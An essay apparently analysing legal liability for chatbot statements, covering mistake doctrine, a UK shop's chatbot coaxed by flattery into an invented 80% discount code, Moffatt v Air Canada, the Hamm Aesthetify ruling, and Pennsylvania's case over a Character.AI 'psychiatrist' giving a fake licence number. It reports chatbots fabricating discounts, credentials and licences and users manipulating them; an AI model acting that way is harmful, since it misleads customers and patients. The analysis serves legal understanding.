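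The buyers lost again on appeal. According to the headnote to the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Chwee Kin Keong and Others v Digilandmall.com Pte Ltd* (2005), the seller had failed on every defence except unilateral mistake. Automation had therefore not released the company from the sales. If the buyers had honestly believed S$66 was a clearance price, the company would have needed another way to avoid selling 1,606 printers at a huge loss.

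The doctrine protects a seller only when the buyer knew or should have known of the mistake, and judges have disagreed about whether "should have known" is enough. In Singapore, a contract is void at common law if the buyer actually knew that the seller was mistaken about a term such as the price, and deliberately ignoring the obvious counts as knowing. Equity, a separate body of rules developed to soften the common law, may let a court set the contract aside if the buyer only should have known but also behaved unconscionably. English judges have doubted the equitable rule but have long accepted the common law one. In Hartog v Colin & Shields (1939), a seller quoted a price for hare skins by the pound instead of by the piece, and the court refused to hold it to a price that the buyer must have known was wrong.

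The error also has to be about the terms of the contract. A seller who means to charge £720 and later discovers that the sofa was worth £1,200 has made a bad bargain and usually can't rely on the law of mistake.

### Whose knowledge counts when a machine contracts

It is harder to establish what a party knew when machines trade with each other. B2C2 traded cryptocurrencies using an algorithm that its owner, Maxime Boonen, had written in June 2016. According to Quimbee's *B2C2 Ltd. v. Quoine Pte. Ltd*, Boonen included "deep prices" that were very favourable to B2C2 to cover its risk in uncertain market conditions. In April 2017 a fault at the exchange, Quoine, cut its platform off from outside market prices, and the algorithm sold ether for bitcoin at roughly 250 times the going rate. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued and won. B2C2 won again in the Singapore Court of Appeal, by a majority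 of four judges, in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), according to Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020).

Quoine argued that the traders on the other side were mistaken about the price and that B2C2 knew it. But a buyer has to know of the mistake before the contract forms, and, as *Algorithmic Contracts* points out, the people involved learned of the trades only afterwards. The majority looked instead at what the programmer knew. Their reason, according to RPC's *Singapore Court of Appeal issues landmark decision in first cryptocurrency related trial*, was that a deterministic algorithm, which always responds to the same input in the same way, generally does only what its programmer set it to do.

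The trial court had considered Boonen's state of mind only when he wrote the software. The appeal judges also considered it up to the moment each contract was made, according to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading*. They asked whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would accept the algorithm's offer, and had set out to exploit that mistake. Boonen had been protecting the firm against a thin market, so the defence failed. Lord Mance dissented. He thought it was enough that a reasonable trader, on learning what had happened, would have seen at once that something had gone fundamentally wrong.

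The majority's reasoning is harder to apply to a language model, because no programmer chose its answer. Kingsley Napley similarly observed that the arguments at trial would have been much harder to resolve if the computer had set its own price limits. UNCITRAL considered a rule on how to establish a party's state of mind when a machine acts for it. One suggestion was to look at the system's design and the circumstances in which the party deployed it, but the commission left the matter to judges.

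The difficulty is smaller than it looks for a shop's chatbot, because the knowledge that matters is usually the customer's, and the customer typed the messages personally. The shop still has to show that it was mistaken. A system prompt instruction never to offer discounts is good evidence that the shop believed it was selling only at list price.

The Singapore test will matter more when customers send their own AI agents to negotiate. A court could then ask what the person who set up the agent knew at any time up to the contract. An instruction to buy a sofa at the best price the agent could find would be little sign of wrongdoing, but an instruction to look for shop chatbots that will agree to absurd discounts would come close to the deliberate exploitation the majority had in mind.

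### The 80% discount of February 2026

The British shop whose chatbot went up to 80% is a good test of all this, although only the shop's owner has told the story. The owner posted it on 6 February 2026 in r/LegalAdviceUK, a Reddit forum for legal questions, with a title describing an order of "£8,000+". Both Hinojosa and dev.ua's *A shopper in Britain convinced an AI assistant* rely on the owner's posts. Neither includes the customer's version or a transcript, and the owner had a strong reason to make the customer look bad.

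The chatbot answered questions, registered orders and collected contact details from 6 p.m. to 9 a.m., when the owner was away. The owner said it had worked well for more than six months. Then a customer spent an hour with it, first getting it to demonstrate its arithmetic, then asking about percentage discounts on a "theoretical order" and pretending to be impressed. The chatbot invented a code for 25% off and eventually raised the discount to 80%.

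The checkout did not accept the code, but the customer placed the order anyway, paid a deposit and asked for the discount by writing the code in the comments box. The owner cancelled the order. The customer threatened to sue, and the owner later reported refunding the money. Neither account mentions a legal claim being filed.

The "£8,000+" could be the price before or after the discount, which makes a large difference:

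| If £8,000 is the price | Full price | Customer pays | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| before the discount | £8,000 | £1,600 | £6,400 |
| after the discount | £40,000 | £8,000 | £32,000 |

The owner said the discount would have cost thousands of pounds, and dev.ua mentions £8,000 worth of goods. Both fit the first row better, so the customer was most likely trying to buy £8,000 of goods for £1,600.

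It isn't clear that the shop ever offered that price. On the owner's account, the conversation was about a theoretical order, and a reasonable person would not normally read a calculation about imaginary goods as an offer to sell real ones. The discount code is better evidence for the customer, because codes are meant to be used. But this one failed, and the comment submitted with the order asked the shop to apply the discount. That looks like an offer from the customer, which the shop was free to refuse. The customer's best reply is that the shop accepted the offer by taking the deposit, much as the automatic confirmations counted against the printer seller in Singapore. A court would then look at the price the checkout showed when it took the money, and at what the shop's terms said about when a contract begins. If the checkout showed £8,000, the customer may have agreed to pay that amount.

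This customer would also struggle to show that the chatbot had authority to make the offer. The owner had put it on the site to deal with customers and take down orders, which might suggest some power over routine terms, but hardly the power to take 80% off the price. The failed code was also a warning that the chatbot's offer did not match the shop's order system. If a court follows the tool approach and treats the chatbot's words as the shop's own, the customer does not need to prove authority but still has to deal with the law of mistake.

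The owner's story is most damaging to the customer's case on this point. Somebody who steers a chatbot from arithmetic to discounts, flatters it for an hour and carries on after the code fails has probably realised that the shop doesn't know about the deal. But "pretended to be impressed" is only the owner's guess at what the customer was thinking. The full conversation might show that the customer sincerely thought haggling was allowed, in which case the shop would have to rely on the size of the discount and the rejected code.

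Consumer law might help a customer who has no contract on the promised terms. Trading Standards Wales explains that false information from a trader that leads someone to buy is a misleading action. Misled consumers still have rights of redress under 2008 regulations, although a 2024 Act has replaced most of those regulations. These rights mainly let people undo a purchase, pay less for it or recover losses. The 80% customer already had a refund, and would struggle to argue that the chatbot had misled them into buying. A business buying £8,000 of stock would not count as a consumer.

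On the owner's account, then, the customer would probably lose.

### Facts that would change the answer

The customer would have had a much stronger case by stopping at 25%. Shops hold 25% sales all the time, so a customer would have no reason to suspect an error. On £8,000 of goods, the discount would be £2,000, which is less than £6,400 but still a serious sum for a small business. Plausible offers are the difficult ones for deployers. When BMW Toronto revoked a buy-back offer made by its chatbot, Hughes (2026), in *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It*, called the offer reasonable. A dealer would struggle to prove that a customer knew a reasonable offer was a mistake.

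It would also matter if the shop had told its chatbot to bargain. The mattress company Eve Sleep used Nibble for this, and The Star's *You can now get discounts by haggling with AI chatbots* (2024) describes a customer who talked the price of a mattress down from £940 to £870. The customer knew they were persuading a machine, but that did not count against them, because the chatbot was there to be bargained with. A shop that uses a chatbot this way is probably bound by the deals it makes, even bad ones. The shop could still argue mistake if the chatbot went far beyond its limits, but only against a customer who could tell that it had.

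Some chatbots can create working discount codes. Gorgias' vendor manual, *Shopping Assistant explained*, describes this as a setting that the shop controls. If the 80% code had worked, the checkout would have shown £1,600, and the customer could have said that the shop's chatbot and checkout both gave that price. The owner's lack of knowledge would also count for less, because the owner would have switched on the feature that made the code possible.

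How staff respond can matter as much as what the chatbot wrote. If the owner had read the comment the next morning and replied, "Fine, we'll honour it," a person with actual authority would have accepted the customer's offer, knowing the price, and the dispute would no longer depend on the chatbot. Dispatching the goods with an invoice for £1,600 would have nearly the same effect. It was safer for the shop to cancel promptly, with an explanation and a refund.

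Unlike the 80% customer, the sofa customer asked an ordinary question and had no reason to doubt a 40% code, so mistake is a weak defence for the shop. The customer's difficulty is showing that they accepted the offer. If they only collected the code, saw it fail and complained, the shop can argue that it withdrew the offer before they accepted it. If they wrote "I'll take it" in the chat and the chatbot confirmed the sale at £720, they have a decent argument that the contract was complete before they reached the checkout. The shop would then need a term to the contrary, and its case would be stronger if the customer had seen that term.

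### Who should bear the loss

Hinojosa argues, mainly on the basis of incentives, that deployers should be bound by their chatbots' promises, since they choose the chatbots and can monitor them. If a business could disown its chatbot's promises whenever they turned out badly, it would keep the savings from replacing staff, pass the errors on to customers, and have less reason to buy a better system. Hinojosa would hold the business to those promises despite a standard disclaimer, because the business presents the chatbot as its official channel. Hinojosa answers the objection that liability would discourage innovation by arguing that it encourages useful innovation, such as more accurate chatbots and proper human review.

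UNCITRAL starts from a similar principle, that a party using an automated system in its trade bears the risk of what the system produces. This holds even if the shop acted in good faith and took care. Someone has to bear the loss, and the shop is better placed to prevent it, insure against it or spread it over many sales.

Those arguments are much weaker when the customer knew the chatbot should not have made the promise. The customer who asked for 80% off could have prevented the loss more easily than anyone, by not asking. If courts enforced such bargains, an hour of flattering a chatbot would be worth £6,400, and people would do it for a living. Large retailers could bear the losses or defend against them, but a small shop that uses a chatbot to answer questions overnight might turn it off, leaving honest customers without an answer until morning.

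The law of mistake can satisfy both concerns because the outcome depends on what the individual customer knew. The shop stays bound to people who believed the chatbot, but not to those who saw the error and tried to profit from it. The harder cases involve customers who suspected an error and chose not to check. Under UNCITRAL's article 8, it would be enough that they ought to have known, which is better for shops than a test requiring actual knowledge. The choice of test could be decisive for someone holding a 50% code. In an English court the shop would have to prove mistake, which for the owner in the 80% case would mean producing the hour of conversation.

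## Who answers for a chatbot's false statement

Customers who cannot prove that a chatbot's promise became part of a contract may still have a claim because what it told them was false. If they relied on a careless false statement and lost money as a result, they can sue for negligent misrepresentation. Consumer and unfair-competition law can apply even when nobody has lost anything, and it lets regulators or consumer associations ask a court to prohibit the statement.

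### What a misled customer has to prove

The best-known chatbot case on negligent misrepresentation is the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia in Canada. The customer had to prove five things:

1. The company owed them a duty of care.
2. Its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
3. It made the statement negligently.
4. They reasonably relied on the statement.
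5. They suffered a loss as a result.

The first two are rarely hard for a shop's customer to show. A business that answers questions about its own goods owes its customers reasonable care, and the sofa shop can't claim that its 40% code was real.

Negligence is harder to apply because software cannot be careless, so the question is whether the organisation was careless in choosing, instructing, testing or correcting its chatbot. A shop would be in a weak position if it never tested its chatbot on questions about discounts before launch, but it would have a real argument if it had tested hundreds of them and fixed each error within a day. English law is stricter on a seller whose false statement persuaded a customer to enter a contract with it. Under the Misrepresentation Act 1967, the seller then has to prove that it had reasonable grounds to believe the statement.

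Reliance has to be reasonable, so most opportunistic claims fail. The customer who spent an hour getting an 80% discount would struggle here for the same reason as in a contract claim.

The claim is worth no more than the loss. Suppose the chatbot promised the customer a sofa for £720, so they turned down the same sofa at £1,000 from a rival whose sale ended that night. The code then fails, and the customer has to pay £1,200. They can claim the extra £200 that believing the chatbot cost them, while a customer with a contract could claim £480, the full difference from the promised price. Someone who saw the code fail and bought nothing has probably lost nothing.

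### Air Canada's bereavement fares

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto, and asked the chatbot about the airline's reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the immediate family. It replied that people who had already travelled could still apply for the reduced rate "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". The words "bereavement fares" in that reply linked to an Air Canada page with the opposite rule, that the policy did not cover requests made after travel.

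Moffatt booked the outward flight that day and the return flight five days later, both at full price. An employee had said by phone that the bereavement fare would be about C$380 each way. There was no evidence that the employee mentioned applying afterwards.

Moffatt applied for the refund on 17 November, well within the 90 days, and spent months emailing the airline about it. On 5 February 2023, Moffatt sent staff the screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Three days later, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed out the link, and said the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. The airline still did not pay, and Moffatt took the case to the tribunal without a lawyer.

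Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called this a remarkable submission. The famous phrase is Rivers's summary of the airline's argument. The argument would have been weak even if a human employee had given the information, since employers are generally responsible for what their staff tell customers at work.

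Rivers held that a chatbot is just part of a company's website, and that the company is responsible for all the information on the site, whether it comes from a fixed page or a chatbot. This reasoning does not depend on how the chatbot works. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked. The chatbot may not have used a language model, since the conversation took place before ChatGPT was released.

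The airline also gave Rivers no evidence of testing or monitoring to weigh against the error when deciding negligence, and Rivers found that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests that courts may in effect be holding companies strictly liable for their chatbots, however careful the companies were. *Moffatt* only weakly supports this, because the airline never tried to show that it had been careful.

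Air Canada also relied on its tariff, the published terms on which it carries passengers, but did not file the relevant part. Rivers refused to accept the airline's description of this contract without seeing the text.

### How the tribunal reached C$650.88

Moffatt claimed C$880, roughly the difference between the price of the two tickets and two fares of C$380. Air Canada denied the claim without producing evidence of its own bereavement fare. Rivers therefore drew an adverse inference, assuming that any evidence the airline held back would not have helped it, and accepted C$380. But this was only the base fare, and Moffatt would have paid taxes and fixed charges on a reduced ticket too. Using the amounts that the Civil Resolution Tribunal gives for each part of the tickets, the calculation in Canadian dollars is:

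| | To Toronto | To Vancouver | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fare | 695.00 | 681.00 | 1,376.00 |
| Fixed charges | 62.12 | 67.12 | 129.24 |
| Tax | 37.86 | 97.26 | 135.12 |
| Total paid | 794.98 | 845.38 | 1,640.36 |
| Total with a fare of 380 | 464.23 | 505.25 | 969.48 |
| Difference | 330.75 | 340.13 | 670.88 |

The award should therefore have been C$670.88. Rivers awarded C$650.88 after making two C$10 errors in the airline's favour, putting the total paid at C$1,630.36 and the reduced ticket to Toronto at C$474.23. With C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees, Air Canada had to pay C$812.02. The airline asked to deduct a C$200 coupon it had offered as a goodwill gesture, but Moffatt denied accepting it and the airline had no evidence otherwise.

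The award gave Moffatt almost exactly what the chatbot had promised, which is unusual for this kind of claim. Damages for misrepresentation should put people where they would have been without the false statement, and Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full fare. Without the chatbot's statement, then, Moffatt would have kept the money but missed the trip. A simpler justification is that a correct answer would have led Moffatt to ask for the reduced fare before flying. Customers can't count on the same result where the true policy would have given them nothing. If Air Canada had offered no bereavement fares, Moffatt would have needed to show some other loss.

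### False specialist titles in Hamm

Aesthetify is a German company that offers beauty treatments, and its two managing directors are doctors who appear in a reality show as Dr Rick and Dr Nick. A consumer association, the Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen, sued the company over its chatbot's answers to three questions on 3 April 2025. The chatbot said yes when asked whether Rick and Nick were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. It called them specialists in aesthetic medicine when asked which specialist title they held, and specialists in aesthetic treatments when asked only whether they were specialists. Every answer ended by offering an appointment.

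In Germany a specialist (*Facharzt*) is a doctor who has completed recognised further training in a field and passed an exam. Neither man had done so, and the second and third titles do not exist.

The association sent a warning letter a week later. It asked for €260 towards its costs and a signed undertaking to pay a penalty if the company repeated the claims. Aesthetify switched the chatbot off at once, then had it instructed to answer neutrally when a question contained the word *Facharzt* and had a filter added to remove the word from its replies. On 23 April the company wrote to the association, conceding that the answers were wrong and calling them a regrettable technical oversight, but it refused to sign or pay.

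German unfair-competition law bans misleading commercial acts that are likely to lead consumers to a decision they would not otherwise make, and false claims about a business's qualifications count as misleading. The association therefore did not have to find a patient who had believed the chatbot. On 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ordered the company to pay the €260 and to stop making the three claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach.

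Aesthetify had argued that the answers were not its conduct, because the chatbot worked autonomously and nobody controlled its individual replies. The law firm HÄRTING explains that the court instead asked whether the company was responsible for the chatbot and had enough influence over it. The company ran the chatbot and could tell it how to answer. The judges took the repair as proof that it could, since the repair had stopped the false answers without difficulty.

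The Hamm judges also relied on a 2021 ruling of the Federal Court of Justice about software that drew up contracts from a customer's answers. The federal court treated the service as the act of the company behind it, even though no human approved each contract. That software assembled passages that people had written in advance, and the Hamm judges accepted that a chatbot might be different. They did not think the difference mattered, because in both cases the company had decided to offer the software to customers.

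The repair is good evidence that the chatbot was a tool under the company's control. It is much weaker evidence that the company could have prevented the error, because filtering out a word is easy once someone has pointed it out. American federal courts similarly exclude evidence of later repairs when a claimant offers it to prove negligence, so that defendants aren't afraid to fix things, but they can admit it to prove control if the defendant disputes having it.

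### Whether the company should have expected the question

In the second half of the Hamm judgment, the court addressed Aesthetify's argument that it had no reason to expect the false answers. The court said this did not matter, because the duty to prevent foreseeable breaches concerns breaches by third parties, and a chatbot is not a third party. It also found that the company would lose even if the duty did apply.

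The judges reasoned that people considering cosmetic procedures obviously want to know whether the doctor is a specialist, especially after years of media reports about botched operations. Aesthetify knew this, because its website advertised its other doctors' specialist titles. It should have expected patients to ask whether its famous directors were specialists, and realised that the chatbot might invent an answer. Since the fix was easy in April 2025, the company could reasonably have made it before launch.

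This argument is strong for obvious questions about a business's main service, above all in healthcare, where the court applied especially strict standards. It would be weaker for a question no reasonable tester would have thought of. But under the court's main reasoning, a deployer would have to stop the false statement in that case too.

The court did not decide whether a company is responsible for errors that users provoke with slanted questions, because it considered the three questions in this case neutral. But the first question included the title at issue, which makes a language model more likely to answer yes. Later courts may find it hard to distinguish neutral questions from slanted ones.

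Under German law, a first breach creates a presumption that the company will repeat it, and usually only an undertaking backed by a penalty removes that presumption. Aesthetify repaired the chatbot and admitted the error within two weeks, but it still lost the case because it would not sign such an undertaking.

The judgment was not final as of June 2026, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026). The Hamm court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice because the case depended on new legal questions about attributing a chatbot's false information to a company.

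### When the false statement is about someone else

A chatbot can also harm people who never used it by making false statements about them. On 28 May 2026 a Munich court, LG München I (2026), ruled against Google over AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. Someone had searched for a publisher's online shop and the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested. The summary began with "Yes" and described the business as known for dubious practices such as subscription traps. It had mixed up the publisher and its subsidiary with other companies.

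Search engines in Germany normally have to act only after someone tells them that a page they link to obviously breaks the law. The court did not extend this protection to the summary, because Google's AI had arranged and evaluated the material in its own words. Above all, the summary contained claims that none of the linked pages made. The first page it cited did not mention the publishers. If Google were not responsible, the publishers would have had nobody to sue, since no other website had made the accusation. Vetrugno, a private-law teacher in Milan, comments in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (2026) that the theory of liability was unusual, although the falsehood was ordinary.

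The judges were willing to consider that a duty to check might begin only when someone complains. Google had received a complaint on 2 February, and a similar summary still appeared eight days later. The court said that once Google knew of the complaint, it could have compared the summary with its sources, even if the error was not obvious.

The ruling was an interim injunction and awarded no damages. The court rejected a small part of the publishers' application and made Google pay 80% of the court costs. Google told The Decoder that the summaries are designed to "reflect" information already on the web (*Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026). Xpert.Digital (2026) reported that Google intended to appeal.

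Four days later, a Berlin court took nearly the opposite view. According to Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), it rejected trademark and unfair-competition claims over AI search summaries, reasoning that users understand them as summaries of other people's websites and that the search engine only provides the technical framework. The law on search summaries is therefore unsettled. But the Berlin reasoning gives little help to a business whose chatbot talks about the business itself, because a patient who asks Aesthetify's chatbot about Aesthetify's doctors does not expect a summary of other people's websites.

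### California's ban on blaming the AI

California's AB 316 (Civil Code section 1714.46) bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from defending themselves by arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. In her office's announcement, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), Assemblywoman Maggy Krell spoke of AI that had coaxed children into self-harm or suicide, but the law's wording is not limited to such cases.

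The law removes a defence but doesn't create a new claim, so the customer still has to prove every element of negligent misrepresentation or another claim. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other parties' share of the fault. In California, Aesthetify could not have argued that its chatbot acted on its own, but it could still have argued that nobody would have foreseen the false titles. A court would then have had to examine how well the company had tested the chatbot.

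As of June 2026, DLA Piper knew of no American decision on a case like Air Canada's or Aesthetify's, so it is still unclear how much difference the ban makes in court.

### Links, disclaimers and vendors

All three companies said users could have found the truth elsewhere. Air Canada pointed to its bereavement page, Aesthetify to the correct profiles of its doctors, and Google to the links beside its summary. Rivers asked why customers should have to check one part of a website against another, and why they should trust the page more than the chatbot. The Munich judges compared Google's summary to a newspaper's front page. A publisher answers for a headline that makes a complete claim, even if the article inside would correct it.

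This was Air Canada's strongest defence, because the chatbot's wrong answer linked to the correct rule. Another tribunal might have reduced the award because Moffatt did not follow the link. A customer who had read the correct page before paying would have a weaker case, because they could hardly claim to have relied on the chatbot.

Aesthetify and Google also argued that everyone knows AI makes mistakes. The Hamm court answered that many consumers particularly trust computer-generated answers because they think machines err less than humans. It cited no survey, and this trust may weaken as people get used to chatbots. The court argued more convincingly that Aesthetify would hardly have put a chatbot on its website if it thought patients distrusted the chatbot's answers. Likewise, LG München I observed that Google's summaries would be much less useful if readers had to check every link. The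 court in Hangzhou did give weight to public awareness of AI errors, but its case involved a general-purpose chatbot.

None of the three companies that lost had put a clear warning next to the false answer. The Munich judges noted that Google's summary gave no hint that it might be unreliable, so a warning might have helped. In a negligence claim, a warning can make it less reasonable to rely on the answer. In consumer law, the test is whether an average customer would still be misled. Small print saying that AI can make mistakes does little to prevent that when the chatbot gives a confident "yes" and then offers an appointment.

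A specific warning should work better. If Air Canada's chatbot had told customers that only staff could confirm a refund, and that they should call before booking, Moffatt would have known what to do. Businesses can also try to exclude liability in their terms, but under British consumer law an unfair term does not bind the consumer. A company that relies on a term must also produce it, which Air Canada failed to do.

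Aesthetify said that an outside firm had built its chatbot and trained it only on the company's website text and answers to common questions, which contained no false titles. The court held the company responsible even if this was true, because German unfair-competition law makes businesses answer for their contractors. In California, the vendor's share of the fault could affect how much the deployer has to pay, because AB 316 does not rule out that argument.

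### When a city's chatbot gets the law wrong

New York City launched a chatbot in autumn 2023 to explain its rules to business owners. Journalists tested it the following March. According to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024), the chatbot told them that employers could take workers' tips, that shops could refuse cash and that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. All three statements were wrong, apart from rare exceptions for landlords. At a panel that month, the city's small-business commissioner had said of the Air Canada case, "That can't happen to government."

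The city then added a more prominent warning to the page telling users not to treat the answers as legal or professional advice. When a journalist asked the chatbot whether it could be used for professional business advice, it said yes. A business relying on such a disclaimer would face a problem related to Air Canada's, because it would have to explain why customers should believe the page over the chatbot.

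The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) found that the chatbot still gave inconsistent answers to identical questions. The office that ran it said it was more than 95% accurate, but the auditors counted every question users had asked in August 2025 and calculated between 84.8% and 92.7%. They also noted that 50 of the 70 users who rated an answer that July and August were dissatisfied, although users had asked more than 2,200 questions and unhappy users may be more likely to leave a rating. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reported that the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and that the city had taken it down by 4 February 2026.

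A business owner who followed the advice would have found it much harder to win a claim than Moffatt did. Courts are reluctant to hold governments to mistaken advice, because officials could then change the law by misstating it. In 1988 New York's highest court let the city revoke a building permit issued by mistake, even though a developer had relied on the permit to build a tower above the legal height. Public bodies also often have special immunities against claims for damages. Unfair-competition law is unlikely to help either, because a city explaining its own rules is not usually engaged in trade.

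Air Canada could have honoured its chatbot's refund policy because the money was its own, but New York City can't let employers keep tips that legally belong to their workers. An employer who kept tips on the advice of the city's chatbot would still have to pay them back. A screenshot of the answer might at least help persuade an inspector or a judge that the employer had not broken the law on purpose.

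## Statements obtained on purpose by regulators and litigants

Regulators, campaigners and lawyers question chatbots to collect evidence. They usually know or suspect that a false answer is false, so unlike Moffatt in the Air Canada case, they can't claim that it misled them. They need a law that forbids the statement no matter who receives it. The consumer association had such a law when it relied on three test questions against Aesthetify in Hamm. Without one, they have to show that the chatbot gives other users similar answers, and one conversation arranged for the purpose may be poor evidence of that.

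### The psychiatrist on Character.AI

Character.AI is a website and app where people talk to chatbots that play characters, most of them written by other users. It has more than 20 million monthly users and 18 million characters. On 1 May 2026 Pennsylvania sued the company that runs it, Character Technologies, over a conversation with one of those characters.

According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), an investigator in Harrisburg opened a free account with his official email address and searched for "psychiatry". He chose one of the many results, "Emilie", whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." He wrote that he had been feeling sad, empty, tired all the time and unmotivated. The chatbot mentioned depression and asked whether he wanted to book an assessment.

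He then asked if Emilie could assess whether medication might help. "Well technically, I could," the chatbot replied. "It's within my remit as a Doctor." It claimed to have studied medicine at Imperial College London, practised for seven years and registered as a psychiatrist with Britain's General Medical Council. The investigator asked whether it also had a licence in Pennsylvania, his home state. It said yes, said it had worked in Philadelphia for a while, and gave the licence number PS306189, which is not a valid number for a doctor in Pennsylvania.

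In the Shapiro Administration's *Governor Shapiro Sues Character.AI*, Governor Josh Shapiro stressed that the conversation took only a few minutes and that investigators had not hidden their identities. The speed helps the state, because a real patient could easily have had the same conversation. The official email address matters less, since nothing suggests that the chatbot considered it. Naming Pennsylvania in the question made "yes" a likely answer from a model already playing a doctor, but a cautious patient would ask the same question.

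Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act forbids anyone except a doctor to practise medicine, purport to practise it, or "hold forth" as authorised to do so. Under the Act, which is decades older than chatbots, a court can order an offender to stop, and the state does not have to show that anyone was injured. *No AI Law, No Problem*, Brown's note for the law firm Duane Morris, presents the state's case against the company as a sign that state licensing laws probably apply to AI tools much as they do to people. The state is seeking an order against the company, not damages. According to the Shapiro Administration, the state is also seeking a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would apply until the court decides the case.

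### "Everything a Character says should be treated as fiction"

Character.AI would not discuss the lawsuit, but it defended the product in a statement to NPR, reported in Michigan Public's *Pennsylvania sues Character.AI over claims chatbot posed as doctor* (2026). The company said that users create the characters for entertainment and role-play, and that prominent disclaimers in every chat tell users to treat what a character says as fiction. It said other disclaimers tell them not to rely on characters for professional advice.

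This is a better defence than Aesthetify had, because Aesthetify's patients wanted facts about real doctors, while many people use Character.AI to make things up. An actor who plays a psychiatrist isn't practising medicine, even if the script includes a licence number. But someone who asks whether the psychiatrist is licensed in their state may be trying to find out whether a real doctor is behind the character. The chatbot's answer then contradicts the disclaimer just when the user most needs the disclaimer. Neither the complaint nor the company's statement gives evidence of how many users believed Emilie.

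The state also has to explain how software can practise medicine. The Next Web's *A chatbot told a state investigator it was a licensed psychiatrist* says this requires a substantial legal fiction, because a chatbot has no intent and doesn't understand what a licence is. The complaint addresses this by accusing the company of practising medicine through its AI system. That makes the chatbot's state of mind irrelevant, but the court would still have to attribute Emilie's words to Character Technologies. The company can argue that a user wrote the character, but Pennsylvania can reply that the company's model generated the licence number.

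The case seems to have produced no ruling before Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Bankruptcy pauses most lawsuits against an American company, but governments can usually continue suits that enforce their regulations. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), two days after the filing Pennsylvania and many other states told the court that any sale would have to address outstanding safety problems, including chatbots that pose as doctors.

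The company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) proposes selling its assets free of existing claims. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the auction for the platform with a bid of more than $32 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The bankruptcy court has scheduled a hearing on the sale for 7 and 8 December, and the company hopes to complete the sale around the end of the month. An injunction against Character Technologies could then have little effect, because somebody else would be running Emilie. The new owner would also have to obey the Medical Practice Act, but Pennsylvania might need to sue it separately and test the chatbot again.

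### Repeating Pennsylvania's test

A month after the lawsuit, a reporter tried the same thing on other services, presenting hypothetical symptoms to chatbots from a list of ten popular companion and role-playing products (White, 2026, *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors*). Five of them, Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI, gave false Pennsylvania licence numbers. Talkie's "Dr. Jenna", a character with more than 37,000 "connectors", gave the number 12345. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim to be licensed under the same circumstances.

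The results make it unlikely that Emilie's answer was a one-off, and they suggest that the role a chatbot is given strongly influences such answers. Kindroid told the reporter that a model set up as a physician will produce a plausible licence number, just as it would invent a patient history, and that it can't look anything up in the state's register. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Report Unlicensed Practice by a Chatbot* points out that no AI chatbot has a licence for any health profession in the state. Any chatbot that claims one is therefore wrong, whatever number it gives.

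Replika's result is weaker evidence than the others. Its character first said it could not give advice and recommended a healthcare provider. It gave a licence number only after the reporter told it that it was a doctor, so the most important claim came from the reporter. A regulator could fairly say that Replika should block false licence numbers even in role-play, but could not use this conversation to show what Replika tells a patient who simply asks for help.

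The bot in the Pennsylvania case gave the television station WNEP a different answer, the licence number of an actual doctor, according to the station's headline. That could be more dangerous than an invalid number, because a suspicious patient who looked it up would find a real licence. The state's investigator had only one conversation with the chatbot and so may have missed its worst answer.

### How The New York Times got its articles out of ChatGPT

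The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its journalism to train the models behind ChatGPT. One exhibit contained 100 examples in which the model GPT-4 received the beginning of a Times article and continued it almost word for word. The complaint also included a conversation in which a user told ChatGPT that a paywall was blocking an article, asked for its first paragraph, and then asked for the next one.

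OpenAI replied in a January 2024 blog post that the newspaper appeared to have manipulated its prompts. It thought the Times had either instructed the model to reproduce articles or "cherry-picked their examples from many attempts". In a court filing the next month, OpenAI alleged that the Times had paid someone to hack its products and had needed tens of thousands of attempts. It said the prompts were deceptive and included parts of the articles, and added, "Normal people do not use OpenAI's products in this way." The Times called the hacking allegation false and irrelevant, and said it had simply prompted the model with the first few words or sentences of its articles.

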